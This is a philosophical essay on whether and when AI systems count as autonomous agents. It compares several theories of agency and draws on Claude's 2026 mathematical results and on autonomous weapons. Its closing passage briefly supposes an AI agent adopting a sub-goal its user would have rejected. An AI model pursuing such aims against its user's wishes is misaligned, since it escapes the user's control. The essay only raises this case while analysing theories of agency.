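# When an artificial system counts as an autonomous agent: shared social worlds, predictability and ordinary judgement

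## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine is an agent

An autonomous agent is, roughly, something that acts by itself rather than as somebody else's instrument. Adult human beings are the standard example. Philosophers, sociologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine could be one, and about what would settle the matter. In a recent case from mathematics, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a five-page paper on 2 December 2026 that solves the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. The byline reads "Claude, Anthropic". According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal version of Claude found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers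 then read it, confirmed it and worked with the model on the wording.

Other people would have left Claude off the author list. The publishing norms in *AI and authorship*, from September 2026, bar AI software from author lists and state that it cannot assume responsibility for a work's conclusions. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) starts from the principle that "AI is a tool" and gives credit only for what the human indispensably contributed, such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. Wording varies even for work from a single company. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. ABC News' *Anthropic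 worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes Alpöge as the solver and Claude as an "AI tool" that helped.

Within two weeks, Claude was described as an author, as something like a colleague, and as an instrument. Which description is right doesn't depend on what the computers produced, since two people could agree on every line of the record and still disagree about whether Claude proved a theorem or Anthropic's staff proved one with Claude.

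### Doing and happening

The argument about credit rests on a distinction that philosophers of action treat as basic, between what happens to a thing and what it does. István Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, illustrates it with two ways of landing on a bed. In one, his dog jumps on him and knocks him over. In the other, his niece shoots him with an imaginary gun and he pretends to fall. He ends up on the bed both times, but only the pretend fall is something he does.

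Zárdai says the difference lies in the role his capacities play. When he pretends to fall, he uses his coordination and his control over his balance, and the pretend fall consists partly in using them. When the dog knocks him over, those capacities play no part in causing the fall.

This account doesn't mention intentions, reasons or plans, so it covers even inanimate things. Zárdai holds that anything is an agent if its overall structure gives it specific capacities, and that it acts when it exercises them. Wolves that nurse their young, acids that dissolve other materials and planets that orbit suns are all agents on this view. Some philosophers require far more of an agent. Helen Steward, whose view Zárdai contrasts with his own, holds that there could be no agents if universal determinism were true.

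On Zárdai's account, the invariant subspace proof fairly easily counts as something Claude did. The record even shows Claude using some of the relevant capacities. On 5 November it read a construction that OpenAI had used for a related and more modest result, and the finished proof borrows from that construction but joins the pieces by a different technique. But the account also credits acids with actions, so counting the proof as something Claude did doesn't show much about Claude. The account also leaves open which action to credit. An office printer that puts the same five pages on paper performs the action of printing, and nobody thinks it has proved anything. People who object to the byline can therefore accept that Claude did something and still deny that it did what an author does.

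### Agency, autonomy, moral agency and consciousness

Part of the trouble is that "agent" and "autonomous" cover several different things:

- Agency is the capacity, or on some views the social standing, that makes something an agent: a system to which people can correctly credit some changes as things it does.
- Operational autonomy is working without human intervention once started. Engineers usually mean this by "autonomy".
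- Self-governance is acting on goals or norms that are the system's own. Philosophers usually mean this by "autonomy".
- Moral agency is being a fit target of praise and blame.
- Consciousness is having experiences, so that being the system feels like something.

Operational autonomy is the least demanding of these. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) say that a thermostat running on a schedule has operational autonomy but not independent agency, which they tie to goal-directed action that the system itself initiates. The US military also defines autonomous weapons operationally, as weapons that, once activated, can select and fire at targets without further human intervention. Zárdai points out that the developers of such weapons do not want them to govern themselves by choosing their own strategic objectives or switching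 sides.

Self-governance is closer to the origin of the word, since autonomy was first a political term for a nation's power to decide its affairs without outside interference. It is much less clear what would make a goal a system's own. Zárdai quotes the philosopher John Martin Fischer, for whom autonomy requires both moral responsibility and "listening to one's own voice", but Zárdai admits to being somewhat baffled by what this would mean. Present AI systems mostly do not raise the hard form of this difficulty because, as Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI*, people still set most of the end goals. A passenger names the destination, or an engineer specifies the coding task, and the system can choose sub-goals and how to carry out plans.

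Moral agency is a separate matter. Resnik and colleagues imagine a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage, but nobody holds the child morally responsible, though people might blame a parent who had a duty to supervise. Resnik and colleagues therefore distinguish causal agency, the capacity to make things happen in the physical world, from moral agency, which they think requires understanding one's duty and being internally motivated to act on it. They find insufficient evidence that current AI systems have what this understanding and motivation would need, including a body, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as shame or guilt. They concede that the question is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower bar and allow current systems a degree of moral agency.

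Something can be conscious without being a moral agent. Zárdai thinks there are good behavioural and neurological reasons to suppose that dogs, dolphins and elephants have experiences, yet people do not treat them as responsible. It is harder to say whether something could deserve blame without feeling anything. Zárdai's working assumption is that a machine with all the other capacities for responsibility would also be conscious, because several of those capacities, such as commiserating with someone, involve experience. This supports the assumption but does not prove it.

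A system that fits one of these notions therefore fits the others less often than their shared vocabulary suggests. Moral agency requires causal agency, since something that cannot act cannot act well or badly. But the three-year-old has causal agency without moral agency, and the missile system has operational autonomy without self-governance. Zárdai worries that interested parties will exploit the confusion. A military could call its weapon "autonomous" in a weak sense and conclude that it needs no supervision. It could also adopt a very demanding sense and present the same weapon as merely automatic, like the air defence systems that already fire without a human decision.

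### A thermostat, a dog and an AI agent

Three cases make it easier to see what a given theory of agency commits its holder to.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. Somebody else chose the setting, and the device doesn't learn from experience. Zárdai's definition would count it as an agent, while Resnik and colleagues do not. Chai and Railton would probably consider it barely an agent. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They see little agency in a motion-sensitive light switch, which has only a fixed response to a stimulus. They attribute a low but real degree of agency to a robotic vacuum cleaner that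 learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust. The philosopher Leonard Dung also divides agency into dimensions.

A dog has wants that nobody specified for it. It learns, and it very likely feels. It lives among people, gets to know their habits and learns to follow some of their rules. But it cannot justify what it has done, and when it bites a visitor, the visitor complains to the owner.

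The third case is an AI agent, a language model that has access to tools and runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Suppose a developer asks one in the morning to make a slow program faster. The model receives the request as text and responds with text that includes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to produce its next command. By evening, the system may have repeated this cycle hundreds of times, dropped a plan that failed, and delivered working code. The developer set the goal, but no person specified the steps or checked the work along the way.

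By late 2026, a day was not a long time for an AI system to work on a task. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude optimised more than 30 of the models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, making them about four times as fast on average in just under four weeks. The same month, the company released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The autonomy here is operational. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, set Claude going to find out whether it could make progress on the theorem, and nothing in the achievement shows whether Claude had a goal of its own.

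### Three questions

Some people think an agent must take part in a social world that it shares with others. They often speak of the lifeworld, a term from the philosopher Edmund Husserl that Jürgen Habermas carried into social theory. It means the everyday world of meanings and practices that people share and take for granted. Someone who walks into a busy bakery knows without thinking where the queue ends, what would count as pushing in, and why the others would mind. Professions build more specialised practices on top of this. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, states the norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians with major results also travel to give talks and answer colleagues' questions.

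The social participation condition says that something is an autonomous agent only if it takes part in a shared social world. A thermostat clearly does not, while a dog does to some extent. An AI agent may exchange messages with people all day, but it is an open question whether it is taking part or only producing the right words. Resnik and colleagues reason similarly when they refuse to call AI systems scientists. They argue that people who share values and agree to abide by them create and maintain scientific communities, and that a system without moral agency cannot be a trustworthy member.

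Who has to account for a faulty result depends on whether the machine that produced it is an agent. The mathematicians recommend a separate category for proofs that nobody yet understands, not even the people who prompted the system. They make the AI company responsible for ensuring that people come to understand these proofs, and ask it to help pay for the work. This arrangement makes sense if the system that found the proof cannot answer for it. Someone who thought that Claude could defend its proofs before colleagues, and be held to what it said, would have less reason to insist on this arrangement.

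Being an agent could plausibly make a system more predictable or less. If people know what a system is after, they can often predict what it will do without knowing how it works. This is the idea behind the intentional stance, the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. But a system that finds its own means can act in ways nobody expected. Zárdai notes that militaries are developing autonomous systems that are defined by objectives rather than fixed behaviour and that learn, so even their designers often find it difficult to predict what they will do. To a milder degree, the same is true of a driverless taxi, whose passenger knows where it is going but not which manoeuvres it will make. Predictability matters for blame because it is hard to fault an operator for what no one could have foreseen. If the machine is not a moral agent either, there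 may be nobody whom it is clearly right to blame for a death, which is one of Zárdai's reasons for wanting a ban on autonomous weapons.

Do ordinary people's judgements that a machine is an agent count as evidence that it is one? A folk attribution is an ordinary person's judgement or way of speaking that treats something as an agent. "The thermostat thinks it's cold in here" is an example, though the speaker may mean it only as a figure of speech. Ordinary people also praise and blame, and Zárdai, following the philosopher Peter Strawson, approaches responsibility by asking when resentment towards someone is appropriate. If that is the right place to start, people's reactions to machines have some bearing on whether machines are agents. But these reactions can be mistaken. Resnik and colleagues compare AI systems with a faulty fuel pump, which a mechanic may call "responsible" for a car's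 poor acceleration but which the owner should repair or replace, not reproach. A person who gets angry at the machine may stop looking for the people who built it or put it to use.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Philosophical arguments about the concept of agency can rule out a definition or show that accepting one claim requires accepting another. The bed example, for instance, shows that two falls can end the same way though someone acted in only one of them, so a definition of action based only on outcomes must be wrong. Such arguments cannot establish whether a particular system has the capacities a definition requires.

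A formal test checks whether a system satisfies a definition stated in mathematics. Claude's own paper, which comes with a version of the proof in the software Lean, illustrates the limits of this approach. Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains, this guarantees that the theorem is proved as stated, but people still have to judge whether the statement is the one they meant. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. Making the same judgement about a formal definition of agency is much harder, because people disagree about the informal notion it would have to match.

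In a behavioural study, researchers put a system into a situation and record what it does, such as whether an AI agent returns to its task after an obstacle or changes course when another agent objects. The results bear directly on predictability and can show how the system responds to the people around it. Researchers need a further argument to conclude that the system is an agent, because a thermostat also brings a room back to its set temperature after an open window has cooled it.

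Surveys record what people think about machines, and laboratory experiments vary one feature at a time to find out what leads people to judge that something is an agent. Both provide facts about the participants, but whether they also provide facts about the machine depends on what agency is. If agency is a capacity inside the system, even a large majority can be wrong about it. On the status view, being an agent means having a standing that a community grants, so the community's attitudes help make the judgement true. Even then, a questionnaire answer is weak evidence of that standing, which would have to show in how people treat the machine when something has gone wrong.

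## Philosophical definitions of an agent and how they classify machines

Most philosophers of action start from a theory that Donald Davidson developed from the 1960s onwards. On this theory, behaviour is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of taking coffee from a cupboard. The desire for coffee and the belief that there is some in the cupboard together cause the movement, and they also explain why it made sense to the person.

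The causal part matters because people often have reasons they don't act on. Someone might have two reasons to open the cupboard, to get coffee and to check for mice, and open it only for the coffee. On Davidson's account, the desire for coffee caused the movement and the worry about mice did not. The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude accidents. In Davidson's own example, a climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson never found a general account of what the right way is.

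### Why the standard theory leaves out machines, infants and animals

On Davidson's theory, a machine would be an agent if it had beliefs and desires that caused its behaviour in the right way. The theory excludes machines only if we add the premise that they have no real beliefs. A belief is about something, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes intentionality that arises in a system itself from intentionality that people supply from outside. A map is about a city only because people drew it and read it that way. Longin thinks the symbols in a computer get their meaning from people in the same way. He appeals to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives good answers in Chinese by following a rulebook. Longin concludes that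 no existing AI system acts in Davidson's sense.

This conclusion is harder to accept for systems that learn. Longin himself says that developers supply a learning algorithm and an environment, and the system then develops its own internal representations to solve its task. Nobody drew those representations, so the comparison with the map is weak. They may still not be beliefs, but showing this would require a theory of belief, which the causal theory of action doesn't contain.

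Infants and animals raise a similar difficulty. Wong (2025) writes in *Interrogating artificial agency* that the prevailing view used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language. On that view, neither a ten-month-old crawling towards a ball nor a dog digging up a bone is acting. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that a definition requiring beliefs and desires excludes most animals as well as machines, so it can't be a definition of agents in general. Their objection assumes that animals lack beliefs. Someone who thinks the dog believes there is a bone under the hedge can keep the causal theory and count the dog as an agent. Longin points out that even adult humans fit awkwardly, because they do so much automatically.

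Wong thinks philosophers have mostly tried to separate what an agent does from what happens to it, as in Zárdai's two ways of landing on a bed. Their examples were healthy adults, so they could assume they were dealing with agents. With an infant, a bacterium or a computer program, we first have to ask whether it can act at all.

### Definitions that do without mental states

Machines can count as agents if agency does not require beliefs and desires. Zárdai rejects the causal theory and defends a capacity view without this requirement, on which even acids and planets act. He considers this breadth an advantage because people can discuss what a robot does without first deciding whether it has intentions or bears responsibility. But it also makes the view of little use for distinguishing machines that are agents from those that are not.

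Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, are more selective. They give three tests:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: the system can change the rules by which its state changes.

An observer applies these tests at a chosen "level of abstraction", which is roughly a list of the features to be observed, and this choice can change the result. Someone who watches an AI agent for a day, recording only what it is asked to do and what it does, may see it give up a method that failed and use a better one from then on. She may reasonably say that its rules have changed. An engineer who observes the whole computation may see a fixed set of numerical weights that turns each stretch of text into the next. At that level only the text has changed, so the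 system fails the adaptability test.

This applies to other systems as well as language models. If a system's next state is f(s, i), where s is its present state and i is the input, then adaptability means that f itself can change. But we can also describe a change in f as a change in a larger state that includes f, under a rule that stays fixed. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent therefore depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described.

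Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, argues that Floridi and Sanders's approach makes the word "agent" nearly empty. Floridi and Sanders first describe an agent as a system that initiates a transformation in its environment, and they grant that on this description "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake", where Jan is a human. Van Lier asks what "agent" then adds to "cause" or "force". Her objection works against this first description, but their three tests are stricter, since an earthquake doesn't seem to change the rules it follows.

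The other complaint, which Popa attributes to Deborah Johnson, is that the level of abstraction chosen for the tests ignores the fact that people design artificial systems and put them to work in a social setting. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky and colleagues, 2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents. If both sides can use the same method, their disagreement is over which features matter, which the method can't settle.

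### Dung's five dimensions

Longin says that narrow definitions admit too few agents and broad ones too many. Neither kind distinguishes a piece of diagnostic software from a humanoid robot. He proposes a scale with intermediate grades. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (online 2024, print 2025), Dung uses five scales, and an agent's profile is its position on all of them.

In Dung's account, the basic dimension of agency is goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung follows Daniel Dennett's intentional stance in holding that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't because there is no state that it keeps seeking.

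High goal-directedness requires a particular way of choosing. The system represents how valuable various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes. It combines the two into an expected value for each action,

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. Then it picks the action with the highest value. A creature of habit only stores how well each action has worked before. Psychologists can tell the two apart with what they call outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for a food, then make the food repellent by pairing it with illness, and watch what the rat does when it next meets the lever. If it presses less straight away, before it has had the chance to learn that pressing now brings something nasty, it must have been taking the outcome into account.

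At the lower level, autonomy in Dung's sense is close to operational autonomy, meaning that the system can set itself in motion. At the higher level, the system also learns enough to develop behaviours and goals that no designer intentionally gave it. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else stepping in. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information for a human to act on. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and corrects it, and high efficacy if it succeeds in the physical world with no human help or monitoring. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency on this dimension, though they score highly on the other four.

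Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which means doing things that are useful only because of what they make possible later. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have this sensitivity if they learn to pass up an immediate reward for a larger total reward. Systems score higher if they can plan coherently over longer periods.

The last dimension, intentionality, means acting for reasons. It is the closest of Dung's dimensions to Davidson's theory, though Dung doesn't divide it neatly into two levels. He looks for beliefs that a system can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence. A dog that knows where its lead is, for example, might use that knowledge to ask for a walk or to find something to chew. He also looks for the ability to consider one's reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He thinks that having both is enough for intentional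 agency, but leaves open whether both are necessary.

None of the five requires consciousness by definition, but Dung makes minimal goal-directedness a condition for the rest. A robot that moved at random might start itself and knock things over, but it would not be an agent.

Dung's definitions classify the three cases from the previous section roughly as follows. He doesn't discuss the thermostat, so its classification is a judgement about how to apply his definitions, as are some of the others.

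| Dimension | Thermostat | Dog | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: brings the room back to a set temperature | Minimal at least, and high if it weighs outcomes | Minimal at least, and probably high, since it compares options with the aim of the task |
| Autonomy | Minimal at most: switches the heating by itself but learns nothing | High | Minimal once started; how much higher depends on what it learns and whether it forms new goals |
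| Efficacy | High, but over one variable only | High | Low to high, depending on its tools and on how closely people supervise it |
| Planning | None | Minimal or somewhat more | High |
| Intentionality | None | Perhaps beliefs; reflection on reasons is doubtful | Can state and revise reasons in words; whether they are reasons for the system is in dispute |

The thermostat's efficacy score looks odd, which suggests that Dung needs to count the range of things a system can affect as well as its independence. The table still shows why he avoids a single ranking. On his account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The dog therefore has more agency than the thermostat, but it can't be ranked above or below an AI agent that plans better and forms fewer goals of its own.

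Dung judged chatbots much less favourably. He wrote that ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy because it did nothing until someone gave it a prompt, and that language models lacked efficacy because they produced only text. He limited the point about efficacy to models without additions, and AI agents now have additions that let them alter files, run programs or operate laboratory equipment. The point about prompts is also much weaker now, because an AI agent needs a person only to start it. Dung accepts that characters in a video game are minimally autonomous, even though somebody has to start the game. He also thought that a chatbot which couldn't carry knowledge from one conversation to another would be poor at planning over long periods. Claude's long run on Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to reconcile with a low score for planning. Dung's definitions can accommodate these changes in the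 systems without revision.

### A rival list

Chai and Railton's 2025 working paper, updated in July 2026, lists seven capacities that overlap with Dung's dimensions but are grouped differently. Chai and Railton list representation, expectation and decision-making separately, while Dung includes all three in high goal-directedness. They also list learning as a separate capacity, which Dung treats as part of autonomy and planning. Autonomy, on their list, is a feature of how a system uses the other six capacities.

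Chai and Railton's list has nothing quite like Dung's efficacy, the ability to change the world, so locked-in syndrome would reduce a person's agency much less by their list than by Dung's. They do remark that programs which recognise digits or predict the shapes of proteins don't usually count as agents, because these programs only predict and categorise. Dung requires self-reflection for intentionality, but Chai and Railton associate it with more sophisticated agency.

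Chai and Railton claim that the capacities on their list work as a unit. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A grain of sand might follow the same path in the current, but the larva uses outside information and its own resources to get there. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, so long as people keep its limits in mind.

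They also connect learning with independence from designers. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. This is decent evidence that a system can acquire skills and strategies that nobody programmed into it. It isn't evidence that a system can choose its own goals, since the developers still decided that AlphaZero should win at chess.

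### Is anything up to the machine?

Some sceptics think these lists miss what is distinctive about agents. Van Lier borrows Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but within limits it settles when to eat, which route to take to the food and how fast to go. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They think it isn't up to the program AlphaFold whether it predicts the shapes of proteins or what method it uses to learn how.

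Self-driving laboratories are harder to classify. An AI system forms hypotheses and designs experiments, a robotic platform carries them out, and the results feed into the next round. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, notes that this cycle can often run for days or even weeks without human intervention. In her paper on language models, van Lier argues that it is defensible to say either that the laboratory decides what to test next or that someone has just automated a larger part of the routine, because the system works alone but within a narrow field and often by a predetermined method.

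Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil try to make the demand more exact. On their account, what an agent can do depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves. Its actions change all three, which affects what it does later. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open all sorts of other objects.

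They concluded in 2024 that language models with tools were not yet agents by this standard. Their main example was Coscientist, a system that could search the web and run a chemical reaction in a real laboratory. They found it more like a tool than an agent, because its developers had prepared it for particular tasks and told it which commands to use. But they thought a case could be made that the characters in a simulated town, built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, were genuine agents within the simulation. A language model controlled each character and stored memories of its experiences for use in later plans.

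Their reasons vary in strength. They treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, as a sign that these models aren't agents, but a person who misremembers is still an agent. Similarly, a new laboratory assistant who is told how to use the equipment is still an agent. The demand for an individual history that produces new goals is more serious. Running for a long time doesn't satisfy it by itself, because a system can work for weeks and have only goals that serve its original task.

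The phrase "up to" raises another difficulty. Steward thinks nothing could be up to anyone in a fully deterministic world. Van Lier finds Steward's arguments convincing but doesn't rely on them. She holds only that if things appear to be up to a system, it makes sense to call the system an agent. This avoids a dispute about free will, but it replaces a requirement about what the system settles with one about how the system appears, which is easier for a machine to meet.

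### Whose goals?

Popa's objection concerns whose goals an AI system pursues. She argues that high-level autonomy is the ability to identify and pursue goals, and that an AI system's goals belong to the people who design and approve it. A machine can set goals for itself, but these are sub-goals that serve something people want. Human goals are therefore constitutive of AI agency, meaning that they are part of what it consists in.

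She illustrates this with an algorithm that monitors a patient's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. Someone who looked only at how the software works could describe this behaviour without understanding it. To understand it, they would need to know that the designers wanted people to seek help and preferred false alarms to missed cases. If the algorithm fails, the designers are responsible, and possibly also the clinicians who judged it suitable for that patient.

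Popa grants AI systems agency in a minimal sense but denies that they are moral agents. Her argument explains why a machine's independence need not free its makers from responsibility. It is less clear that the source of a goal affects whether something is an agent at all. A courier who doesn't choose where the parcels go still delivers them, and animals didn't choose to want food. Popa replies that evolution only looks like design, whereas designers really do have purposes for their machines. That is true, and it means somebody can be held responsible for the machine, but it doesn't follow that the machine isn't doing anything.

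Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are sceptical about existing systems, but they also hold that every autonomous system begins with goals that a designer or nature gave it. Chai and Railton make the related point that external goal-setting isn't inherent in agency. Natural agents, including humans, form and revise their own end goals, and nothing in the idea of an agent prevents a machine from doing the same. Externally set goals are better evidence against self-governance than against agency, but they don't rule out self-governance, because a person can adopt a parent's or employer's goal as her own.

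### What a definition can prove

All these definitions support only conditional conclusions. For example, if agency is minimal goal-directedness, and an AI system has it, then the system is an agent. But the definition can't show that agency is minimal goal-directedness.

Definitions also tend to assume the answer their authors need. Dung assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how AI systems differ. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately avoid making life or consciousness a condition. Both choices are reasonable for comparing machines, but neither is an argument against the view that only living or conscious things can act. Dung acknowledges this and says his account can be read either as a description of what agency really is or as a useful tool for research and ethics. He defends it mainly on the basis of its usefulness,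 which supports the second reading more directly.

Wong distinguishes two approaches to finding out whether a machine is an agent. In the architectural approach, researchers identify the internal organisation that makes action possible in undoubted agents, then look for it in other systems. Davidson's theory belongs here, as do theories that require the organisation of a living body. In the behavioural approach, researchers judge a system by what it does, as a field biologist would judge an unfamiliar creature.

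The architectural approach can be chauvinistic, because a machine might act through an organisation that no animal has. The behavioural approach leads people to attribute agency too freely. Wong recommends using both, and argues that people would stop attributing agency to a system if they found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency.

Wong's discussion of ChatGPT shows how the two can differ. In one set of conversations, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Wong still had doubts, partly because the systems of 2024 did poorly on puzzles that test abstraction and reasoning. That reason is weaker now that a model has settled a decades-old problem in mathematics. He also argued that people know how developers train these models but don't fully understand how the training produces their abilities, and this reason has held up better.

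### Thresholds or degrees

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend thresholds for agency against John Symons and Syed AbuMusab, who think that treating agency as a matter of dimensions and degrees is more realistic and more useful for the ethics of AI. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that calling something an agent changes how people treat it. For example, the owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. They also distinguish trusting an agent from relying on a machine. If language models were agents like us, people could give them responsibilities without supervising them.

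Agency alone doesn't justify trusting a system or leaving it unsupervised. A cat is an agent, but people don't trust it with breakable things. To be left unsupervised, a system would need to be reliable and understand what matters to others, and it might pass a threshold for agency without meeting either condition.

Degrees are therefore better for describing machines, because a profile keeps differences that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Decisions still need thresholds. A journal has to accept or refuse an author, and a hospital has to decide whether software may act without a clinician's approval. Basing each threshold on the capacities relevant to that decision makes more sense than looking for one line between agents and everything else. Dung keeps such a line, at minimal goal-directedness, but it is so low that bacteria are above it, so we learn very little about a machine from knowing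 that it is above the line too.

Most of these definitions could in principle apply to a creature that had never met another. Dung's five dimensions don't mention other agents, and neither do Floridi and Sanders's tests or Zárdai's capacities. Chai and Railton bring in communication, joint planning and self-regulation by norms only for more sophisticated agency. Popa insists on the social setting because people design and use the machine there, but she doesn't require the machine to be a member of it. Davidson is a partial exception. His definition of action mentions only beliefs, desires and causes, but he argued elsewhere that a creature can have beliefs only if it communicates with others about a world they share.

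## Arguments that an agent must share a social world

Davidson's claim that belief depends on communication is one of several grounds for the social participation condition, the claim that an agent must take part in a shared social world. People who accept the condition can mean three different things by it:

- The developmental version: a creature needs social life to become an agent, though it may later carry on alone.
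- The continuing version: an agent that loses its place among others stops being an agent.
- The self-governance version: a creature can act without any social life, but needs one to act on goals and norms that are fully its own.

Suppose a sailor grows up in York and then spends twenty years alone on an island. He is still an agent under the developmental version because of his upbringing, but not under the continuing version, since he no longer has company. Hardly anyone would say that he has stopped acting, which counts heavily against the continuing version.

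To test the developmental version, we need a thought experiment about a person who has never met anyone, because real babies die without care. Suppose a girl somehow grows up alone on an island, where she learns to find water, crack nuts and build a shelter. Most of us would say that she acts. A defender of the condition can answer that we are picturing an ordinary woman who happens to be alone, when nobody knows what such a life would do to a mind. The intuition doesn't settle the question, so we have to look at the arguments, and the islander, the dog and the AI agent are useful cases for testing them.

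### The background that gives actions their meaning

Husserl's lifeworld is the world as people experience it before science redescribes it in formulas. A room, for example, feels warm before anyone reads a thermometer. Durt (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, explains that Husserl came to philosophy from mathematics and spent his career on the relation between mathematics and experience. Husserl thought science rests on this everyday world and that scientists had forgotten that it does. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, quotes his remark that the lifeworld is "given prior to all ends", meaning that people can pursue a purpose only in a world that already contains things to pursue it with.

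Alfred Schutz turned this into a theory of social action. In his account, a person acts by picturing the completed act and working towards it, and she forms that picture using a stock of knowledge that she mostly got from other people. Much of this knowledge concerns types. For example, someone who posts a letter relies on postal workers she will never meet to do what postal workers typically do.

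Habermas added an account of justification. When a person says something seriously, she implicitly claims that it is true, that she is entitled to say it, and that she means it. Her hearer can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. The lifeworld supplies everything that nobody is currently challenging, and people become able to speak and act by growing up in it.

We can put the shared argument like this:

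1. To act is to pursue an end that means something to whoever pursues it.
2. An end has meaning only against a background of things, uses and practices that the agent takes for granted.
3. Agents get that background from others and keep it up with them.
4. So only something that shares a background with others can act.

Husserl's remark about ends supports premise 2, but the conclusion also needs premise 3, which is much easier to doubt. The islander takes for granted that the stream is for drinking and the flat stone is for cracking nuts, though nobody taught her either. She can't queue, marry or post a letter, because those actions exist only among people. The argument therefore shows that many human actions need a social world, but not that all action does. The dog also has a background, and shares part of it with the household, since the lead by the door means a walk to both the dog and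 its owner.

Even if we grant premise 3, Schutz's account would support only the developmental version, because the sailor brings his stock of knowledge to the island. Habermas gives a better argument for the self-governance version. Someone who has never had to justify a norm to anyone may follow it all her life without asking whether she should. The islander might come to question her own habits, but people plausibly learn to ask themselves for reasons because others asked them first.

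The AI agent constantly depends on this background. When a developer asks it to make a slow program faster, "slow" means slow for the people who use the program. Durt argues that AI differs from earlier technology because it navigates things that have meaning for people. A self-driving car has to respond to stop signs as drivers understand them, even if it recognises them differently and experiences nothing. He concludes that AI is neither merely a tool nor a subject.

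Noller agrees that AI belongs to the lifeworld, but as an extension of human agency and not as a separate agent. He compares it with glasses, which change how their wearer sees, and with a thermometer, which gives a reading that someone has to interpret. AI is more closely involved with people than either, since people supply the data it learns from and must always supply the purposes it serves.

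This is a useful warning against inferring that a machine is an agent because it belongs to the lifeworld. A bakery's till belongs to the lifeworld too, but it doesn't take part in the life of the shop. Noller's reason for denying that AI is a separate agent is less convincing, since purposes set from outside count against self-governance more than against agency. His view of AI as an extension of the user's agency also fits badly when an AI agent adopts a sub-goal that its user would have rejected.

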